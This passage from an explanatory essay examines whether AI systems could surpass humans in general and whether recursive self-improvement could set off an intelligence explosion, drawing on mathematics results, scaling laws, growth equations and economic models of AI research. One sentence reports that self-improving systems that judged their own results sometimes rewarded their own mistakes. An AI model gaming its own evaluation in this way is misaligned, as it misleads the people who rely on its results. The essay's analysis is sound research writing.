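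These programs are specialists, so the results of language models matter more for judging whether machines have a general advantage. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. Few if any mathematicians could do that across so many specialities. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so even a perfect score would only match what experts can do together.

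Persuasion is a very different skill. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. If this holds up, there is considerable room above the level of paid professionals.

Humans and machines were closer in forecasting. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, were more accurate than the best language model, GPT-4.5, with an average squared error of 0.081 compared with 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026, so these figures may already be out of date.

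### The status of the mathematical claims

Solving an open problem is better evidence of room above human performance than solving one with a known answer, provided that the solution is correct and new. Early claims often failed to meet these conditions. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* reports that OpenAI announced in November 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by Paul Erdős, but the model had only found overlooked solutions online. Ten days later the company Harmonic said that its model had solved another, which had been open for more than 30 years. The proof was correct, but Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, said that the model had solved the easier of two versions and that it was about as hard as a competition question.

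The claims of autumn 2026 are far more serious. The table gives their status in late November, based mainly on MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*.

| Claim | Checks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude, 20 November) | Outside experts certified the proof in Lean | Verified by computer, prize undecided |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI, 8 September) | OpenAI's own Lean check, favourable opinions from mathematicians | Proposed solution, probably correct |
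| A stronger Navier–Stokes result (Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November) | None outside the team when first reported | Unverified |
| Part of the Yang–Mills problem in quantum physics (OpenAI, 26 October) | An outside group assessed the Lean version favourably | The rest of the problem remains open |

The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines long, so its credibility depends on Lean, in which a small program called the kernel checks each step against the axioms of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, and that the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, verifiers also confirmed that the theorem matched Riemann's original statement and relied on no unproven assumptions. Michael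 Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. An error in the proof would now be very surprising.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving each of the Millennium Prize Problems, still lists the Riemann hypothesis as "active". Before the institute awards a prize, its rules require that a solution be published, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it.

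OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result calls for more caution. The company says its system proved that a smooth force can drive a fluid initially at rest to unlimited speed in a finite time, at which point the equations break down. Three days later, the Clay institute called the problem "apparently" settled. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof but had learned very little from it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the later result by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, as stronger, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had yet checked it.

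It is hard to tell from these results how far machines could surpass the best humans. Navier–Stokes had been open for about 90 years, but mathematicians were already close to solving it. The Riemann hypothesis seemed much further from a solution. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected it to remain unsolved until 2035, and that in October the mathematician Terence Tao suggested humans and AI together might prove it by 2050. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks. That is good evidence that experts had underestimated how much room there is above human performance, though a joint proof can't show how far Claude would have got alone.

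It is also unclear what kind of advantage the machines had. In October an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the full Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that this proof combined many ideas people had "toyed with" but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. This sounds more like better memory and patience than a new kind of thought. But his first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it was completely different. The length of that proof may also be misleading. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has compressed it to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original.

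### Perfect play and pure chance

The most intelligent machine imaginable could only draw against a careful adult at noughts and crosses. Draughts is far more complicated, with about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, but it too had little room above the best human play. Marion Tinsley lost only seven games in a 45-year career, two of them to the program Chinook. In 2007 Chinook's creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, and his colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

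Chance also limits how accurate a forecaster can be. The best forecast for a fair coin is a 50% probability of heads, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. For events with a 10% chance of happening, the lowest possible average error is 0.09. A forecaster's error therefore can't fall to zero unless the events are completely predictable, and nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' 0.081 was avoidable.

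### Chaos

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error at the start is e₀ and it doubles every T days, then after t days it is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some limit L, which happens at

t = T × log₂(L/e₀)

Halving e₀ therefore adds T days to the forecast, however accurate the measurements already are. If T is 1.5 days, instruments twice as accurate extend a ten-day forecast to 11.5 days. Extending it to 25 days would require errors about 1,000 times smaller.

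The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this. Errors in small features, such as single clouds, double much faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in the measurements extends forecasts by less than the one before. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that making the errors ten times smaller would extend forecasts of everyday weather by up to five days, and that the ultimate limit was about two weeks.

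A more intelligent forecaster can make better use of the same measurements, and AI programs have already beaten the best conventional weather models on most metrics. Even a more intelligent forecaster can't recover information that the measurements don't contain, but people might not need that information to protect themselves. They can build houses that withstand a storm without predicting it a month ahead, and a better engineer could build those houses more cheaply.

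### Problems that grow too fast

Suppose a charity has a list of 40 donations and wants to know whether some of them add up to exactly £10,000. Each donation is either included or not, which gives 2^40 combinations, or about a trillion. Every donation added to the list doubles the number of combinations, so if a computer checks every combination, making it 1,000 times faster lets it handle only about ten more donations in the same time, since 2^10 is 1,024.

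A better algorithm helps more than a faster computer. In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni described a method that splits the list in half, computes every total for each half, sorts the totals and looks for a pair that adds up to the target. Each half has only 2^20 combinations, about a million. The work doubles with every two extra donations, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle about 20 more donations rather than 10, but the work still grows exponentially.

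The P versus NP question is whether some method avoids exponential growth altogether, so that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. MathWorld lists it as unsolved. Most experts think the answer is no, which would mean that even a superintelligence could not solve every large case exactly. This may matter less in practice, because many practical cases have structure that makes them easier, as with the shortest route through 85,900 points, and a delivery company would be happy with a route 1% longer than the best one. But if people are already within 1% of the optimum, a machine could improve on their routes by only 1%.

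### Scaling laws

Hardware helps language models in a more regular way. When a model learns to predict text, developers measure its error by how improbable it considered each word that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this error falls as a power of the computing used in training:

error = k × C^(−0.05)

C is the amount of computing and k is a constant. Ten times as much computing multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a constant to the formula for the part of the error that no model can remove. For example, a sentence that begins "It was cold, so she put on her" might end with "coat" or "gloves", and no model, however intelligent, could reliably predict which.

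Although these look like severely diminishing returns, a small gain in accuracy can make a large difference on a long task. Suppose a system must complete every step correctly and has the same chance of a mistake at each one.

| Mistakes per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 34 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 0.25% | 78% | 277 |

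The gains in accuracy per step shrink from row to row, from one percentage point to half a point to a quarter, but each gain doubles the length of task the system can manage. Akshit Sinha and colleagues make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They also found that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, so the steps are not independent. But a system that notices and corrects its mistakes can keep going for much longer than the table suggests.

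The argument leaves out other things that skill at long tasks must depend on, such as reinforcement learning and better methods. If mistakes per step fell only as fast as the error in predicting text, each doubling in the last column would require a million times more computing. METR's time horizons have doubled many times with a far smaller increase each time. The scaling law for text is therefore not enough to determine whether such gains will continue.

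### Thinking, data, experiments and other people

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop: two years of thinking and analysis, and eight of laboratory work and trials. A machine that thought a million times faster would reduce the total to about eight years. Better judgement could help more than speed. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If a machine chose drugs well enough to raise that to two in ten, half as many would have to be tested for each approval. How much a machine could improve the choice depends partly on how well existing data predict which drugs will work.

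Missing data are an absolute limit in some fields. No historian, however brilliant, can reconstruct a lost book by Aristotle word for word if no copy or quotation survives. But people often can't tell whether information is missing or just hard to extract. Scholars could not open the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius burned at Herculaneum in AD 79 without destroying them. By early 2024, three students had used machine learning on X-ray scans to read more than 2,000 characters of one scroll.

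Other tasks are limited by the need for people's consent. A superhuman negotiator could find terms that suit both sides of a border dispute, but parliaments would still have to debate them, and voters might reject them. Superior persuasion would weaken this limit, which is one reason the results on donations matter.

Mathematics has almost none of these obstacles. It needs no laboratory or permission, and software such as Lean can check a finished proof. We should expect machines to surpass people in mathematics early and by a wide margin, so their lead there is a poor guide to their lead in other fields. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

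### Where a general advantage would show

Tests of a general advantage should use tasks where thought is the main limit and the best people still fall well short of the best possible performance. This rules out noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly, and forecasting next month's weather, where thought is not the main limit. Pure calculation is also a poor test, because a pocket calculator outperforms people at it without being generally intelligent. Open problems in mathematics and the design of faster algorithms both qualify, but they resemble tasks developers already train models on.

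Tests in fields where success is harder to check automatically would add more evidence. Machines and leading biochemists could design proteins for the same purpose, with the same data and number of laboratory tests, to see whose worked. Machines and human planners could run the planning of similar hospitals and be compared on waiting times and deaths. Historians could ask for explanations of puzzling documents while keeping back newly discovered ones that would confirm or refute the answers. Developers can't easily give a model millions of marked attempts to practise on in these fields, so if one system beat the best specialists in most of them, its advantage could hardly come from practice at mathematics and coding alone. If it won only where a computer could mark the answers, that would suggest a collection of trained skills, even if each was far above human level.

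## What recursive self-improvement adds to the argument

Machines might surpass human performance much sooner if they did AI research themselves. If this recursive self-improvement kept accelerating progress, it would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which machines at roughly the human level could soon be far above it.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good published the original argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

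Most of this argument does not require intelligence to be a single thing, because a collection of specialists that included a superb machine designer would meet the definition. The process would stop, though, if this collection designed a successor that was better at law and medicine but no better at designing machines. An explosion requires each machine to improve on the last one's design ability by enough to keep the process going. That is easy to take for granted if a single quantity lies behind every ability.

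In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers divided the argument into three premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine with human-level intelligence.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers expects each step to come fairly soon after the last unless something prevents it, such as a war or a ban.

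Prinz (2013) explains that the first premise rests on the argument about brain emulation. The premise could be true even if human intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, because a copy of a brain would include all of them.

The second premise is that people will create AI by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence* gives programming as a likely example, since all known software seems improvable. Brain emulation is a less convincing example because a better scanner would make the copy more accurate, not more intelligent. The premise depends on some systems being more intelligent than others overall, and on improvements to the method producing systems that are more intelligent in that sense.

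The third premise requires the strongest assumption. Chalmers supports it with a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before. After 49 such increases, the machines will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if each percentage gain is only nine-tenths of the previous one (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), they will never reach even three times the starting level. The thesis rules out shrinking gains of this kind, but it has a definite meaning only if intelligence can be measured on a scale with a true zero and equal units.

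Chalmers notes that he could replace intelligence in his argument with another capacity. The argument would then need only a capacity that helps machines produce more of that same capacity, such as skill at AI research.

### An explosion without generality, and the reverse

Machines can surpass people without designing their successors. Human engineers built Deep Blue, and AlphaGo Zero learned Go through self-play, using a method that people had designed. Human-led research could also make language models better than people in most other fields, even if progress never sped up. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible can still expect superhuman machines, as François Chollet did in his 2017 essay.

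A research loop could also run on research skill without broad generality. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program built on language models, found improvements that cut the training time of such models by 1%. Halving the training time would take about 69 savings of that size. A program that kept finding them would not need unrelated skills, such as driving a car, running a shop or settling a dispute.

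The models that came out of such a loop might not be general either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that improve their own answers, training or tools. The systems improved most where a reliable check was available, such as a program that verifies proofs. Systems that judged their own results sometimes rewarded their own mistakes. Nearly all the papers measured improvement against a fixed test, with people still checking the outcome. Such a loop could make machines' abilities more uneven, improving them quickly in mathematics and coding but slowly wherever quality is hard to check.

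An intelligence explosion would fit several views of what intelligence is. LeCun could describe it as a specialist in AI research producing better specialists, and Deutsch could accept it as a rapid gain in speed and memory.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he questions only whether their intelligence would then grow faster and faster for long enough to leave people far behind. He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it.

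He first argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort had to rise 18-fold to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling at the same pace, a trend known as Moore's law. Using machines as researchers would not solve this, because the remaining problems are themselves harder.

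He also expects bottlenecks. If a machine speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Physical limits may slow growth too, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Lastly, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing has produced roughly linear gains in performance.

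This last argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on the choice of scale. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that linear progress in chess Elo ratings is exponential progress in the odds of winning. Nothing in the games shows which description is right. Chalmers's proportionality thesis has the same problem, since it could be true on one scale and false on another.

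Thorstad has a better objection to the evidence for the thesis. Chalmers pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability led Alan Turing to design a computer while an average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. If so, general intelligence is different from design ability, and increasing intelligence might do little to improve design.

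Bostrom's argument has a similar weakness. He defines the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. To get an explosion, he supposes that the difficulty falls as intelligence rises. He cites the regular doublings of Moore's law, assuming that the effort behind them was roughly constant. But that effort increased, so the historical record suggests that improvement became harder.

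The most useful reply to Thorstad is a reader's comment under *Summary*, an online summary of his article. The reader agrees that intelligence is too vague to support a tight argument, and proposes basing the argument on the amount of research work instead. If AI lowers the cost of a year's worth of research far enough and fast enough, the total amount of research can grow faster than the problems get harder. Progress would then accelerate even though each improvement took more work than the last.

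The reader also doubts that accelerating growth is so extraordinary, since the world economy may have grown this way over the very long run. Thorstad warns about such trends with an example from 1960, when researchers fitted an accelerating curve to the world's population and calculated that it would become infinite in 2026. Population growth has slowed instead, and forecasters expect the population to level off.

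### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for the race between growing research effort and increasing difficulty. Ord explains how others have adapted it to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the level of the technology, here the amount of research work an AI system does per unit of computing. dA/dt is how fast it grows.
- L is the amount of research labour.
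- λ shows how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β shows how quickly ideas become harder to find. Each time A doubles, the same researchers' percentage rate of progress falls by a factor of 2^β.
- δ is a constant for how productive researchers are.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers, labour is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

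dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

and k is another constant. Growth is exponential if r is exactly 1, faster if r is above 1, and slower if it is below 1.

If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.3. When A doubles, the AI workforce doubles, which multiplies the rate of progress by 1.74. Harder problems divide it by 2^0.5 = 1.41, so the growth rate rises by about 23% with every doubling. If β is 1 instead, then r = 0.8. Harder problems now divide the rate by 2, so the growth rate falls by about 13% with every doubling. The table shows the level of A in both cases, and in a third where the two effects cancel, assuming A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

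| Time | β = 0.5 (r = 1.3) | β = 0.8 (r = 1) | β = 1 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.72 | 1.65 | 1.61 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 21 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 years | 2,154 | 20 | 10 |
| 3.3 years | 4.6 million | 27 | 13 |

In the first column, A becomes infinite after 1/(r − 1) = 3.33 years, though the equation would stop describing the real world before then. Ideas become harder to find in all three columns, including this one, so Thorstad's point about ideas is not enough to rule out an explosion. The outcome depends on whether ideas become harder to find faster than research effort grows.

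The table also shows that it would be hard to tell early on which column matched reality. After six months the highest and lowest values differ by only 7%, which is less than the likely error in most measures of AI progress.

### Ord on the length of each cycle

In this equation, A measures how efficiently AI systems do research, not how intelligent they are. Ord therefore says the equation describes an efficiency explosion or, more exactly, a labour explosion. He thinks it may still give a lower limit on what could happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But nobody knows how to quantify that kind of progress, so there is still no model of an explosion in intelligence itself.

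The equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas each new AI system takes time to design and train. If each system took six months to build and its ability were the square of the previous system's, ability would rise from 2 to 65,536 in two years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability would still be finite at any later date. Ord proves that ability can become infinite by a certain date only if the time needed to build each system shrinks fast enough for infinitely many systems to be built before then.

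The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985. If AI systems did all the work of making computers faster, each doubling in speed would halve the time to the next. The doublings would take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, the first five would take about 46 months and every later one would take a month. Speed would then increase 4,096-fold each year but never become infinite.

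Ord's result therefore doesn't rule out very fast progress. A vertical curve requires short cycles, but growth can be faster than exponential without them. He thinks it plausible that AI research would speed up as machines took over from people, continue at a fast exponential rate once the cycles could get no shorter, and then level off. Even if AI made research only ten times faster and nothing else changed, a decade of progress would take a year.

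He also warns that a measure can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. If a system stops making mistakes on one kind of task, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only reached 100%. METR's time horizon could behave similarly. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses, but the system might still be bad at learning from a few examples.

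### Tadepalli on capability and efficiency

The simple equation treats research as a single quantity of work, so enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. The economist Karthik Tadepalli finds this implausible. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could have done better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, all of which contribute to progress. AI can then improve in capability, which is the share of the tasks it can do at all, or in efficiency, which is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

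If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well progress on one task can substitute for progress on another, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would make research at most about six times as productive as people alone. With 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. If only capability improves, a fixed number of computers must cover more tasks, and the AI workforce does not grow. An explosion therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough.

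Tadepalli estimates a return for each of them. A return of 1 on efficiency means that doubling the total research effort doubles efficiency, which is just enough to keep progress at the same pace. Progress accelerates if the return is above 1 and slows if it is below. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07.

For capability, he combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of the 96 tasks METR used. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power, which he leaves out to see what software could do alone.

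| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because its return was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations.

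The efficiency return is very uncertain because its sources give very different figures. According to one, the computing needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Another, which counts only improvements that help models of every size, implies a gain of about 9% a year. The first figure alone would give a return of about 1.4 and the second about 0.1, and averaging them does not make the result reliable.

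The capability estimate also deserves less confidence than its size suggests, because it assumes that how hard a research task is for AI depends only on the task's length. Choosing which problem to work on may take an experienced researcher an afternoon, but it could be harder to automate than a month of programming. If such tasks make up even a small part of research, they could slow the rest of the work for longer than the model predicts.

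Tadepalli acknowledges other gaps. His model includes only the computing needed to run AI researchers, not to train new AI models or carry out experiments. Both omissions make an explosion look easier. On the other hand, AI never fully automates research in his model, and an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task. The model could therefore miss an explosion that came from superhuman judgement.

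### Whether experiments would hold it back

Suppose a company has enough computers for ten large experiments a month. A million AI researchers could not run more than ten, though they might choose better ones or learn the same things from smaller ones. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone depends on how well extra thinking by researchers can replace extra computing power.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily thought can replace computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used the elasticity of substitution, which shows how strongly companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If it is above 1, thought can largely replace computing, but if it is below 1, a shortage of computing eventually limits progress, however much thought is available.

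The two models gave opposite answers. The first assumes that only the total amount of computing matters. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, so the estimate was 2.58. The second assumes that useful experiments have to be almost as large as the best current AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that the price of one experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thought is useless without more experiments.

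Neither result is reliable. The study has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The companies did not publish how much computing they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

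If the second model is right, the growth equation implies that even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could not set off an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of computers, unless each discovery made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this exception unlikely, because progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

### What AI companies have observed

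AI already does a large part of the work at the companies that build it. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. But writing code is only one part of research. If programming took 40% of researchers' time and AI reduced that to nothing, research would go about 1.7 times as fast.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure. It divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time spent on each, and rated how far AI had taken them over. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and Tadepalli notes that it published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check how it rated particular tasks.

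This change is very rapid, but it does not mean that progress has sped up equally fast. If AI could do 26% of the tasks without help and none of the others, then under Tadepalli's formula even unlimited AI labour would raise research output to at most about 2.2 times what people could do alone. The real division of work is less clear-cut, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Claude helps with much of the rest.

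The pace of progress seems to have nearly doubled since October 2025, if METR's comparison on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index is sound. AI speeding up research could explain this, but so could more computing power and more staff. A single increase also doesn't show that each improvement is making the next one come sooner, because AI could double the pace of research once and then leave it at the new level.

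Researchers' opinions do not settle the matter. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, who generally agreed that AI could come to improve itself. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. Company researchers see more of the evidence but also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample may favour those who already took the idea seriously.

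### The data that would decide

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model explodes, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. Companies could supply much of this information by recording each year how much computing their best current methods need to match a fixed set of old results, and how much human and AI labour went into improving those methods.

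*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, also separates capability from efficiency. According to Tadepalli, it focuses on directly measuring how strongly one quantity responds to another, whereas he derives those responses from a model of tasks. His method needs more assumptions but makes better use of past data. Direct measurement would be more attractive if companies published more.

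A company could test whether computing is a bottleneck by asking 40 research teams to reduce the cost of reaching a fixed score. Ten teams would have ordinary resources, ten would have ten times as much AI labour, ten would have ten times as much computing for experiments, and ten would have both. If extra AI labour achieved little without extra computing, an intelligence explosion based on software alone would look much less likely. The experiment would have to last long enough for the teams to use up the easy improvements.

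Ord suggests that companies should also report how long each cycle of improvement takes, especially the main stages of training. If training a new model still took months however good the AI researchers became, that would limit how often the gains could compound. He cautions that growth over a short period can't prove or rule out an intelligence explosion, because the relationship between ability and progress may change later.

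None of these measurements would show whether the resulting machines were becoming more generally intelligent. Outside researchers could check this by testing each new model in fields where computers can't mark the answers, such as hospital planning. Faster AI research would be producing broader ability if models improved in these fields about as fast as in coding and mathematics, but mainly better specialists if their performance in these fields fell further behind.
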